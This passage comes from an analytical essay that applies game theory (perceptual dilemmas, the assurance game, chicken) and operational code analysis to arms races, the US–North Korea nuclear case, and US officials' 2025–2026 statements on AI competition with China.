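The doubts can be much larger. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides most want mutual restraint, but each believes that the other most wants to race alone. The next table shows the contest as government A sees it. The first number is A's own rank for the outcome, and the second is the rank A thinks B gives it.

| What A believes | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
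| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

A thinks racing is B's dominant strategy, so A races to avoid its worst outcome. B thinks the same about A and races too. If each knew the other's true preferences, they would be in an assurance game, where mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

The psychologist Scott Plous argued that the nuclear arms race was a contest of this kind. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, set out to test the usual model, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and the Soviet Union. The evidence came from a survey of the US Senate, a survey of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and a review of both countries' political declarations. Plous concluded that the superpowers did not share one table of payoffs, as players in a prisoner's dilemma do. Each had a different table in mind, and neither table matched the true payoffs.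 (An experiment that Plous (1987) published under the same title tested which strategies draw people out of such a dilemma.)

Plous has stronger evidence for what senators wanted, and what they thought Moscow wanted, than for the claim that they were wrong about Moscow. Senators can report their own preferences and beliefs, although politicians have reasons to tell a researcher that peace comes first. Showing that they were wrong requires knowing what Soviet leaders wanted, and for that Plous relied on stand-ins and public declarations. If Soviet leaders did want to be the only ones armed, the senators were right, and arming was America's best reply.

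The senators' suspicion has some support in at least one case, the hydrogen bomb. The psychologist Morton Deutsch writes that when the US decided to build the bomb, its leaders expected the Soviet Union to exploit it if it built one first, and he thinks they were probably right. Deutsch thinks both superpowers were tempted to get ahead as well as afraid of falling behind, and he uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe them.

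Australian researchers later asked federal parliamentarians, members of the Chamber of Commerce, soldiers and peace groups about the same two superpowers. Answers differed between groups, but respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. They often thought that both superpowers were aggressive and that nuclear war was not unlikely.

The difference may come from the respondents' positions, since the senators were describing their own country, while the Australians were judging two foreign ones and had less reason to excuse either. Perhaps the Australians were more accurate and the senators flattered the United States. Or perhaps the Australians saw two countries arming and inferred that both wanted to dominate, which is the error each superpower makes about the other in a perceptual dilemma. Both explanations fit the responses, so opinions alone can't settle the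 question. The choice of model was still in dispute when Plous (1993) published *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* The same caution applies when European officials describe the United States and China as equally bent on dominating AI.

A perceptual dilemma can last because each side's conduct fits the other's fears. A frightened rival and a greedy one would both race, so racing alone should not make officials more suspicious. But officials who know their own intentions are good can easily assume that a well-meaning rival would trust them, so they become more suspicious when it races.

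### When misjudging the rival changes the outcome

*Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990), which develops an argument first published in 1982, argues that errors about a rival's preferences cause wars only in a narrow range of cases and sometimes prevent them. Scholars often blame wars on misperception and assume that governments that understood each other would have kept the peace.

A government has a dominant strategy of racing if it does best by racing whatever its rival does, so it will race whether it thinks the rival eager or reluctant. Stein's example is the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940 and 1941, which earlier scholars had classified as a deadlock. Each country preferred war to a compromise. Either might have expected the other to give way and been surprised by the war, but neither would have acted differently if it had read the other correctly. Surprise therefore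 shows only that a government's expectations were wrong, and the error may not have affected its choice.

Errors about a rival can change a government's choice only when that choice depends on what the rival does, as in the assurance game and chicken. Stein calls a government with the assurance ranking a reciprocator and one with the chicken ranking an opportunist. A reciprocator restrains only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to restrain. With the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 for T, R, S and P, an opportunist restrains only if it thinks its rival is *less* than 50% likely to restrain. The same error about a rival therefore has opposite effects in the two games.

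| Government's own ranking | It overrates the chance that its rival will race | It underrates that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Races, as it would have anyway | Races, as it would have anyway |
| Assurance | May race against a rival that would have held back | May hold back alone |
| Chicken | May give way when it did not have to | May race into a rival that will not give way |

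Stein finds cases of both kinds in the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union made an opportunist's error when it placed missiles on the island, expecting the United States to accept them, because Washington was prepared to respond in kind. It then withdrew the missiles because it believed the United States was determined to stand firm. If Washington was not prepared to go to war, that belief was also wrong, and it helped to prevent a war. In AI, an American official who ranks the outcomes as in a game of chicken and exaggerates China's determination might accept second place unnecessarily, but the exaggeration would also prevent the outcome the official fears most.

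Errors also affect what a government wants its rival to know. A reciprocator that others mistake for an aggressor gains by correcting them. An opportunist, like a player in a game of chicken, has reason to hide its willingness to yield.

Stein's claim about dominant strategies holds when each government makes a single choice alone, but is less secure when governments can negotiate. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma could both gain from an enforceable treaty. If one wrongly thinks the other is in deadlock, it has no reason to propose the treaty. It races, as it would have if they could not negotiate, but its error means it misses the agreement.

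Two further parts of Stein's argument fail when applied to the assurance game. Stein reviews nine games that an earlier study had found in historical crises, and shows that misjudging the rival never changes what one of the two players does and only sometimes changes what the other does. None of the nine is an assurance game, where such errors do the most damage. Stein also concludes that if neither side has a dominant strategy but each believes the other has one, their errors help them coordinate. This is true of two opportunists who each think the other is certain to race, since both will give way, but two reciprocators with the same belief will both race, which is the perceptual dilemma. Stein's analysis of one-sided errors is consistent with this, since it includes a reciprocator mistaking another reciprocator for an aggressor as one of two ways in which misperception causes a war that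 both could have avoided.

To show that a mistaken belief mattered in a particular case, an analyst has to know what the government would have done without it. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) emphasizes how hard this is. Stein adds that historians who study only the crises that ended in war will exaggerate the harm mistaken beliefs do, because they leave out the cases where such a belief kept the peace.

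Stein also separates errors about what a rival wants from errors about what it can do, but the two often overlap. In the mid-1950s, American analysts had solid evidence of how quickly Soviet factories could build bombers. They assumed the factories would build as many as they could, and so predicted a "bomber gap" that never appeared. Estimates of when China could match American AI have the same weakness, because the answer depends partly on how hard Beijing is trying.

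### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use these words more precisely:

- Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities.
- Misperception is imperfect observation of a rival's actions.
- Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen, or about how much it now trusts you.

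Stein's term "misperception" is close in meaning to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's "mistrust." But mistrust need not be an error, since a government may be right to be unsure. A perceptual dilemma is an extreme case in which both sides mistrust each other and both are wrong.

In the basic model, each government is either normal, meaning it has the assurance ranking, or bad, meaning it always takes the aggressive option. Both governments choose at the same time. A normal government can safely choose peace if it thinks the chance of facing a bad rival is at most one minus the trust threshold. With S at −5, that limit is one in eight.

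Peace requires trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A suspects that B is bad. A then takes the aggressive option. B knows about A's suspicion, so it expects this and does the same, even if it is normal too. On this account, a China that fully believed American assurances would still race if it thought Washington distrusted China.

Misperception matters when one government moves first and the other responds to what it sees. If the second government sees accurately, moving in turn makes restraint easier, because the first can no longer hope to race against a restrained rival. It compares R and S with P, so its threshold is (P − S) / (R − S). With S at −5 this is 78%, down from 88%. But if the second government mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten, and races in reply, the first needs to be 86% sure that its rival is normal. If this happens one time in four,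 even certainty that the rival is normal would not justify restraint.

A single mistaken sighting of racing can badly damage trust. Suppose B thinks there is a 3% chance that A is bad, and would mistake A's restraint for racing one time in ten. If B then thinks it sees A racing, its suspicion rises to 24% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If its suspicion had started at 30%, it would rise to 81%.

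Stein doubts that misperception matters much when governments take turns, since the second can respond to what the first has done, but this requires the second to see what the first did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that misperception is more likely when actions are hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations, and when the two sides share little history or culture. AI is probably hard to observe too, because a government that quietly stopped training a powerful model might look, from outside, much like one that had not.

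In the model, two normal governments eventually learn to trust each other if both know when a move has been misread, because the government that made the move can try again. If only the observer knows what it thought it saw, the other government can't tell whether the next hostile act is a response to a misreading or a sign of bad intentions. One error can then start a spiral of conflict, and some of these spirals never end.

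Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict between governments that want only security can remain fairly common even when misperceptions become extremely rare. This challenges the political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose model implies that such governments will seldom fight, especially as their information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result depends on governments that care only about the current round. A more patient government might hold back once or twice to see how its rival responded.

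Taiwan is an example of two governments reading the same events differently. At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference, the American defence secretary and the Chinese defence minister each said the other side was changing the status quo. Most Americans saw House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island as consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation. If each side also assumes that the other interprets events as it does, it will mistake the other's response for unprovoked aggression.

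### Why a wrong image lasts

More information does not necessarily correct a government's mistaken belief about how its rival ranks the possible outcomes. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous or they are confident in the theory. In a psychology experiment that Jervis cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the suits and colours reversed than ordinary ones, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards at first. Evidence about another government's intentions is far more ambiguous than a playing card, and that government may be trying to deceive.

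Jervis does not think this habit irrational. An official with good reason to think a rival aggressive should be suspicious of its proposals, and nobody could reason while revising every theory to fit each stray fact. In AI policy, an official who attributes the prisoner's dilemma ranking to China has grounds to treat a Chinese offer of joint limits as an attempt to make America restrain itself alone. An official who attributes the assurance ranking to China can treat the same offer as sincere. Both are reasoning consistently, and the offer may not change either official's mind. But Jervis suspects that officials and scholars more often keep an established view too long than give it up too soon.

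During the Cold War, some scholars thought the superpowers were caught in a spiral of mutual fear, while others thought only firm deterrence would hold the Soviet Union back. Jervis argues that the two camps differed in what they believed the Soviet Union wanted, and not really in their values, methods or general views of international relations. The spiral theorists assumed that it was a cautious power acting out of fear, and offered little evidence for this. Analysts of AI competition could easily make the same mistake by showing that a perceptual dilemma is possible and then assuming that Washington and Beijing are in one.

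An official who is right about a rival has not necessarily weighed the evidence better than one who is wrong. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous report about Nazi Germany into his existing view of Hitler, much as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view happened to be correct.

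## How a perceived game can be inferred

Officials almost never say how they rank the four outcomes, so researchers infer the ranking from speeches, official documents, answers to questions and actions. The most systematic method for speeches is operational code analysis, which uses the verbs in leaders' public statements to infer their beliefs about cooperation and conflict. Nathan Leites introduced the term "operational code" in a 1951 study of the Soviet Politburo. In 1969 Alexander George turned the idea into ten questions about a leader's beliefs, such as whether politics is harmonious or full of conflict and how much control anyone has over events. In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published a way to answer the questions with numbers, and a computer can now do the counting.

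### Counting verbs

The Verbs in Context System (VICS) treats each verb and its subject as one piece of data. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) describes the steps. The coder first notes who is acting. In an American president's speech, "I", "we" and "the United States" count as self, while "you", "Israel" or "Hussein" count as other. The coder then decides whether the action is cooperative or conflictual, and whether it is a word or a deed. These answers determine the verb's score.

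| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward (cooperative deed) | +3 |
| Promise | +2 |
| Appeal or support | +1 |
| Oppose or resist | −1 |
| Threaten | −2 |
| Punish (conflictual deed) | −3 |

*The VICS Test*, a master's thesis by Luengas (2020), gives an example from Donald Trump's 2015 speech announcing his candidacy. In "Iran is taking over Iraq", the subject is another country and the action is hostile, so the coder records "other, punish, −3".

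Three of the resulting measures matter for games:

- I-1 describes the speaker's own side. It is the percentage of its actions that are cooperative minus the percentage that are conflictual.
- P-1 is the same calculation for everyone else's actions.
- P-4 is the speaker's own side's share of all the actions, which analysts read as a sense of control over events.

Suppose a speech mentions 20 actions by the speaker's side, 15 of them cooperative, and 40 by others, 22 of them cooperative. I-1 is 75% minus 25%, or 0.50. P-1 is 55% minus 45%, or 0.10. P-4 is 20 out of 60, or 0.33. I-1 and P-1 ignore the strength of each verb, so a mild appeal counts as much as a large gift.

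Walker and his co-authors used human coders, who trained for about six hours and then agreed with one another about 90% of the time. Later studies often use Profiler Plus, a text-analysis program that applies the same rules to every sentence.

### From scores to a ranking

Leaders mostly use cooperative verbs to describe their own conduct, so an I-1 of 0.50 is not unusually cooperative. *Individual Leaders and the State* (Walker, Schafer and Lambert 2025) reports an average of 0.53 for 130 leaders from different regions and periods. The analyst therefore checks whether a leader's I-1 and P-1 are above or below average. P-4 counts as average if it is within one standard deviation (a measure of how widely leaders' scores spread) of the mean.

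Walker's theory of inferences about preferences then converts these results into rankings. In the 2025 version, I-1 and P-4 give the speaker's own ranking, and P-1 and P-4 give the ranking the speaker attributes to the other side. The theory calls the outcomes settlement (R), domination (T), submission (S) and deadlock (P). Deadlock here means mutual conflict, not the game of the same name.

A leader with an above-average I-1 and an average P-4 gets the ranking R, P, T, S. Operational code analysts call this assurance, although the usual assurance ranking puts T above P. Both rankings give the same results in the three comparisons that identify a game.

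### The United States and North Korea

Canbolat and Dyson (2023) used the method in *Dominating the Superpower* to explain why the United States failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They collected public statements by three American presidents and three North Korean leaders, kept the sentences in which one side spoke about the other, and ran them through Profiler Plus. The table shows how far each leader scored above or below the average of 255 leaders.

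| Leader | Others' conduct (P-1) | Own side's conduct (I-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| George W. Bush | +0.07 | +0.25 |
| Barack Obama | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| Kim Il-sung | −0.50 | −0.55 |
| Kim Jong-il | −0.39 | −0.38 |
| Kim Jong-un | −0.45 | −0.25 |

All six leaders counted as average on P-4. The presidents were above average on both P-1 and I-1, which implies that they had the assurance ranking and attributed it to North Korea. The Kims were below average on both, which implies that they had the prisoner's dilemma ranking and attributed it to the United States. Canbolat and Dyson use P-1 for a leader's own ranking and I-1 for the attributed one, the reverse of the 2025 rule. This does not change the results here, because each leader's two scores are on the same side of the average.

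They then applied the theory of moves, a variant of game theory in which players start from an existing situation, take turns and think several moves ahead. North Korea could escalate by continuing its weapons programme, and the United States by threatening or using sanctions, sabotage or force. In the game the presidents perceived, the United States should apply pressure, wait for North Korea to give way, and then reward it, which would give both countries their favourite outcome.

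Events in 1993 and 1994 roughly followed this path. North Korea announced it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Clinton administration considered a military strike. Former president Jimmy Carter then obtained a promise to negotiate, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the North's nuclear programme in exchange for energy aid.

The freeze could not last in the game the Kims perceived, because each side would gain by cheating. North Korea secretly began enriching uranium, the United States found out in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", but his administration kept offering benefits in return for disarmament. Bush's scores are closer to that conduct than the phrase is.

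If Canbolat and Dyson are right, the presidents made the opposite error to the one in a perceptual dilemma. They wanted a settlement and wrongly believed that North Korea wanted one too. The error affected what they did, because a government with the assurance ranking chooses according to what it expects its rival to do. The Kims may also have misjudged Washington, but their ranking would have led them to keep building weapons anyway.

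The model fits North Korea less well. A player in a prisoner's dilemma who thinks several moves ahead should foresee that the United States will escalate, and should settle to avoid a mutual conflict. North Korea did not settle, so Canbolat and Dyson assume that it only pretended to. The historical record supports this, but the scores did not predict it. The Kims also made so few public statements that Canbolat and Dyson could not track changes over time, and used a single set of scores for each leader's whole rule.

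### Where the method goes wrong

VICS codes words literally. In a campaign speech in January 2016, Trump complained that the United States protected South Korea, Germany, Japan and Saudi Arabia for almost nothing. Luengas notes that VICS codes each "we protect" as a reward from the speaker's side and "they pay us peanuts" as a reward from the other side, so the complaint is coded as both sides rewarding each other. In a passage where Boris Johnson compared the European Union to the Italian Mafia, VICS coded 11 of 14 actions as cooperative.

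Luengas then used 41 speeches by Trump, Johnson and the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi to test whether such errors distort a leader's whole profile. Luengas argues that nationalists should be less cooperative than the average leader, so average or high scores would suggest a bias. None of the three scored significantly below a reference group of 168 politicians on the measures of cooperation, which Luengas counts as support but calls only suggestive. The support is weak because the thesis has no scores for nationalists who are not populists, which would help show how low an unbiased score would have been. The miscoded sentences are more persuasive evidence of bias than these statistics.

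Luengas also compared Trump's and Johnson's speeches from before and after they took office. VICS did better in this comparison, although it included only five speeches by Trump as president and six by Johnson as prime minister.

| Leader | I-1 before office | I-1 in office | Change Luengas expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 0.256 | 0.462 | Rise |
| Trump | 0.297 | 0.352 | Little or none |
| Modi | 0.799 | 0.714 | Rise |

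Johnson's score rose as he went from campaigning against the European Union to negotiating with it. Luengas could not explain why Modi's score fell, though translation errors may have contributed.

The thesis does not discuss how a small change in a leader's score can change the inferred game. In Trump's row, the I-1 score rose by only 0.055, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but this took it from below to above the reference group's average of 0.346. Under the rules used for North Korea, this would change the ranking that Trump attributed to rivals from a prisoner's dilemma to assurance.

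The method's developers have the same difficulty in their study of Israeli leaders. Benjamin Netanyahu's I-1 was 0.54 and Ehud Olmert's was 0.52, while the average was 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Because of that 0.02 difference, Netanyahu was classified as a "partner", who most wants mutual cooperation, and Olmert as a "rival", who most wants mutual conflict. Walker and his co-authors also infer that Netanyahu would respond more aggressively to a Hamas attack than Olmert or Ariel Sharon would, but call this a relatively weak inference.

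The conversion rules have also changed. Below-average scores with average control produce a prisoner's dilemma in the North Korea study but a rival in the 2025 study. Under the newer rule, the Kims would prefer mutual conflict (P) to a settlement (R), so there would have been no settlement to negotiate. The two versions therefore rank R and P differently, and that ranking shows whether an agreement is possible.

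Reference groups also differ. Johnson's overall I-1 score of 0.355 is just above the average of Luengas's 168 politicians, but more than one standard deviation below the average of the 130 leaders in the 2025 study. Different software versions may explain part of this difference, so a score is only meaningful when compared with a reference group coded in the same way.

Even accurate coding would measure only what leaders chose to say in public. John F. Kennedy was belligerent in private at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, and historians know this only because records of his private conversations survive. Walker and his co-authors dealt with this problem in 1999 by treating a president's speeches as the code of the whole administration, shaped by advisers and by what audiences expected. That approach suits a study of government policy but not a study of a president's private beliefs.

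When a leader spoke can also matter. George H. W. Bush's and Clinton's scores stayed fairly stable while they were in office, but Israeli prime ministers described their own side's actions in more hostile terms in quarters with more terrorist attacks. Their descriptions of others did not change significantly.

Canbolat and Dyson defend using speeches partly on the grounds that inferring preferences from actions after the fact risks circular reasoning, and relying on a researcher's judgement risks subjectivity. They add that leaders seldom make consistently hostile speeches about countries they plan to cooperate with. This is a fair argument for using verb scores to detect a general attitude, but deriving a full ranking of four outcomes from that attitude requires much more data.

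None of these studies codes speeches about AI, and the method would fit that subject poorly. It measures how a speaker talks about treating other countries, whereas governments race in AI mostly through what they do at home. "We will give our allies the best American AI" would probably count as a promise, although it describes a race for customers. "We will build the most powerful models" might not count as either cooperation or conflict.

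### Documents, surveys, interviews and actions

A strategy document commits a government more firmly than a speech does, and researchers can compare successive documents. *An Operational Code Analysis of China's National Defense White Papers* (2018) treats the white papers that China published between 1998 and 2015 as evidence of the collective beliefs of three generations of leaders. But several agencies usually negotiate such a text, and a sentence may survive because each agency reads it differently. The drafters also know that rivals, allies and companies will read it, so they are unlikely to admit that their country would exploit a rival's restraint or could live with second place. Documents therefore tend to make T look lower and S look worse than officials believe they are. Less formal texts, such as articles by Chinese military authors or the statements by members of Congress that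 researchers have scored by machine, can reveal disagreements that a negotiated document hides.

Researchers can use surveys to ask about the outcomes directly, as Plous did with American senators, and to ask what the rival wants. The researcher usually writes the outcomes, so the answers are sensitive to wording. A respondent who rejects a "pause" might accept "limits with inspections", though both are forms of restraint. *Subjective Game Structures* (2025) describes a way to reduce this problem. In the study, 141 Israelis and 86 Palestinians named two opposing courses of action for each side, then described the results of all four combinations. They rated each result for their own side and the other by choosing a picture, such as a tree with more or fewer leaves. Independent judges removed answers that did not contrast cooperation with confrontation.

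About 70% of the Israelis' games and 40% of the Palestinians' were ones in which both sides could get their best outcome at the same time, as in the assurance game. The participants were university recruits and visitors to Israel, not officials, so the study shows that researchers can draw out a perceived game but doesn't show what governments believe. Participants also chose the actions in their games, which makes their answers harder to compare.

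Surveys of serving officials are rare, and a few dozen refusals can distort the results if hawks and doves refuse at different rates. In China, an official who contradicts the leadership's position takes a personal risk, so agreement with that position is weak evidence of what the official believes. Expert surveys on China are easier to run, but the experts do not make the decisions.

Interviewers can ask officials questions that speeches leave unanswered, such as whether they would still race if inspectors confirmed that the other side had stopped. Interview samples are small, though, and often consist of former officials. Former officials can speak more freely, but they may also tidy up their reasons in hindsight, and their successors may see a different game. When Edelman, the former Obama official, says that talk of a race mostly justifies policies adopted for other reasons, he is interpreting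 the motives of people now in office.

Actions are harder to fake than words, and officials seem to notice them more. The political scientist Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and found that actions influenced the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public or private statements did. A rival's actions are therefore good evidence of the ranking officials are likely to attribute to it, although officials may misread those actions.

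Most actions reveal little about a government's own ranking of the outcomes, since heavy investment in AI fits all four games. A costly signal is more informative because a government with hostile aims would be unwilling to send it. A country that opened its data centres to foreign inspectors before its rival did would give up the chance to race in secret, which a government that most wanted to race alone would have little reason to do.

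### Four questions for any text

The three comparisons and the attributed ranking give four questions to ask of a speech, document or interview:

1. If the speaker were sure that the rival would hold back, would the speaker still want to race? (T against R)
2. If the rival raced, would the speaker rather race than hold back? (P against S)
3. Would the speaker prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race? (R against P)
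4. How does the speaker think the rival would answer these three questions?

Most texts answer only one or two of these questions. An invented example, of a kind common in debates on AI, is "If we slow down, they will not."

| Question | What the sentence reveals |
|---|---|
| 1. Race against a restrained rival? | Nothing |
| 2. Race against a racing rival? | Yes, if the speaker means it as a reason not to slow down |
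| 3. Prefer mutual restraint? | Nothing |
| 4. What would the rival do? | It would race even if the speaker's country held back, for reasons the sentence does not give |

Suppose two officials say this, one with the prisoner's dilemma ranking and the other with the assurance ranking. In this example, the ranks from 4 to 1 are the worth of each outcome, and both officials see a 10% chance that the rival will hold back.

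| Official's ranking | Chance the rival holds back | Expected payoff from restraint | Expected payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Assurance | 10% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Assurance | 90% | 3.7 | 2.9 |

If both officials see a 10% chance that the rival will stop, both race and can give the same reason. An official with a deadlock ranking could also give that reason. If they see a 90% chance, the official with the assurance ranking stops and the other continues.

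A second sentence from the speaker could settle the matter. "If they stopped, we would stop too" points to an assurance game. "Even if they stopped, we should press on" rules out assurance, but the speaker could still perceive either a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, depending on whether they would accept a binding agreement. Without such a sentence, an analyst should leave questions 1 and 3 unanswered rather than infer the answers from the speaker's reputation.

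One piece of evidence in the North Korea study is weaker when tested against the same questions. In October 2002 Kang Sok-ju, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, said that if the country disarmed, it would be "beaten to death" like Yugoslavia or the Taliban. His remark answers the second question, because it describes disarming alone as a disaster, and part of the fourth, because it attributes aggression to the United States. It does not show that North Korea would have kept its weapons programme if it had felt safe.

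Canbolat and Dyson read the remark as consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but a frightened government with assurance-game preferences could have made it too. North Korea's secret enrichment during the Agreed Framework is better evidence for their view, although some observers think North Korea broke the agreement after the United States failed to meet its own obligations.

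## What the White House and US agencies say

Donald Trump's officials have said many times that America should race if China does, which answers one of the four questions. Evidence on the other three comes mostly from remarks about other subjects, such as European regulation, trade talks or the duties of AI companies.

### Before 2026

The Biden administration wanted a lead as well. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. But Biden accepted some limits. In October 2023 he ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.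 A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* judges that the Geneva talks made no meaningful progress, and notes that diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese side. Biden's officials evidently preferred some narrow forms of mutual restraint to none, which is evidence against deadlock. Their record fits either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game with little trust.

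After returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said he suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted protection from competitors.

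None of these reasons depends on what China does. If regulation kills an industry and shelters its biggest firms, it would do so even if Beijing regulated just as strictly. Vance's argument therefore implies that a mutual race is better than mutual restraint, which is the preference that defines a deadlock game. However, he was mainly addressing European governments about their rules for American companies, and someone could reject those rules and still accept a joint limit on the most dangerous systems.

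The AI Action Plan of July 2025 pays more attention to danger. Michael Kratsios signed it with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They acknowledged that researchers poorly understand how the most advanced models work, which makes the models hard to trust in defence, and recommended research on how to interpret and control them. They also wanted the government to test whether such models could help someone launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons. They reasoned that because America leads, the risks in its models show what its adversaries will soon have. The danger of adversaries having such models is a reason for America to stay ahead.

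Neither Vance nor the plan's signatories said that mutual restraint could be better than winning. Vance gave reasons to think restraint would be worse than an open race. The signatories made winning the goal and didn't compare it with a joint slowdown. They proposed to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules, and to enforce chip controls more strictly. Wanting to hold China back fits all four games, not just the prisoner's dilemma, because in each of them a government that races would rather its rival did not.

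### Bessent in 2026

Official language changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. Some members of the administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent, according to ChinaFile, and Trump ordered a system of voluntary 30-day reviews before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the economic talks with Beijing, became the main official speaking about AI and China together.

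In May, during the leaders' summit in Beijing, Bessent described plans for a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also called it "of utmost importance" to keep America's lead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent doubted that China would be discussing AI at all if it were ahead. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the safeguards and then spread them to the world. Such an agreement doesn't fit any cell in the two-by-two table, because it combines joint limits with American control over those limits.

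Bessent said in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, ranking it above safety and job losses, as Seth reported. The line is not in the prepared text that the Treasury published, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*. That text treats AI as a source of economic power, listing it with shipbuilding and pharmaceuticals among seven industries in which "America must lead", and Bessent's concern there is which countries will write the rules of the next economy.

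Ranking that danger first does not by itself make the contest a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, if racing alone adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning, it is worthwhile only when the gap between first and second place is more than four times as large as the danger of haste. Bessent said only that the gap was larger than the danger, not by how much.

On 9 September he went further, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Suppose he meant this literally, and that S is −50 while R, T and P are 4, 3 and 2. The trust threshold is then 52/53, or about 98%. An official with those payoffs would race even if China were 95% likely to hold back, although they would most like both countries to hold back. Very hostile language about losing is therefore compatible with an assurance game.

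A week later Bessent said he was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks" and on keeping the two countries' systems from splitting apart. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, noted that the administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down, citing the race with China. Bessent's ranking of the outcomes probably did not change in a week. He was about to meet the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and had a reason to sound open to agreement, so the contrast reflects audience and timing more than belief.

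In an interview in October, Bessent said that he wanted "safe acceleration". Asked about AI executives who warned that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, adds that the administration reserves the right to intervene if a lab pushes ahead despite safety concerns. These positions appear to favor restraint whether or not China slows down. But *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Bessent also compared the executives to the fictional killer Hannibal Lecter saying "stop me". That sounds like a dare to companies that ask for rules instead of stopping themselves. If Bessent had expected them all to slow down, he would have had to explain how America would keep its lead.

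He gave an unusual reason for keeping the lead. He said that without it, America would lose its leverage in negotiations with Beijing. If that is his main reason, he may be racing to get a better agreement, and racing today would be weak evidence of whether he would accept limits later. The same argument can also be used to postpone limits forever, because a larger lead always brings more leverage.

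The speech Bessent prepared for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November is the most cooperative text of the year. In it he announced a dialogue on superintelligence that would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the word does not mean that officials now expect machines that far exceed human abilities.

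Misreading a rival changes a government's choice only in an assurance game or in chicken, so Bessent's concern could point to either. But a channel for reporting incidents mainly addresses what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call misperception, such as mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. It does not address mistrust, which is doubt about whether the rival wants restraint at all. Bessent proposed no inspections or cap on development, and in the same speech he said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

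### Trump on brakes and guardrails

Trump dismisses the danger more bluntly. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for the industry to slow its most advanced work. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared predictions that "everybody's going to be dead" to global warming and other things he calls hoaxes.

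If the danger were zero, the RAND model would give mutual restraint and a mutual race the same value, and any benefit lost by waiting would make the mutual race worth more. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax and expects large benefits from AI should therefore see a deadlock.

Trump's reasons for rejecting cooperation also suggest that he doesn't have the assurance ranking. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, adding that a leader doesn't "open it up". If he had that ranking but too little trust in China, his obvious objection would be that China might cheat. He cited the US lead instead. A verifiable joint halt would preserve that lead, so his answer makes most sense if he wants the lead to grow or never considered such a halt. He may also have understood the question differently, since "integrate" suggests pooling technology, and a government can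 refuse to share its models while accepting limits on them.

Roussel and colleagues found that if losing control would do enough harm, a state with a large lead has reason to pause, since it would probably win anyway. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead, which would make sense if he thinks the harm is small.

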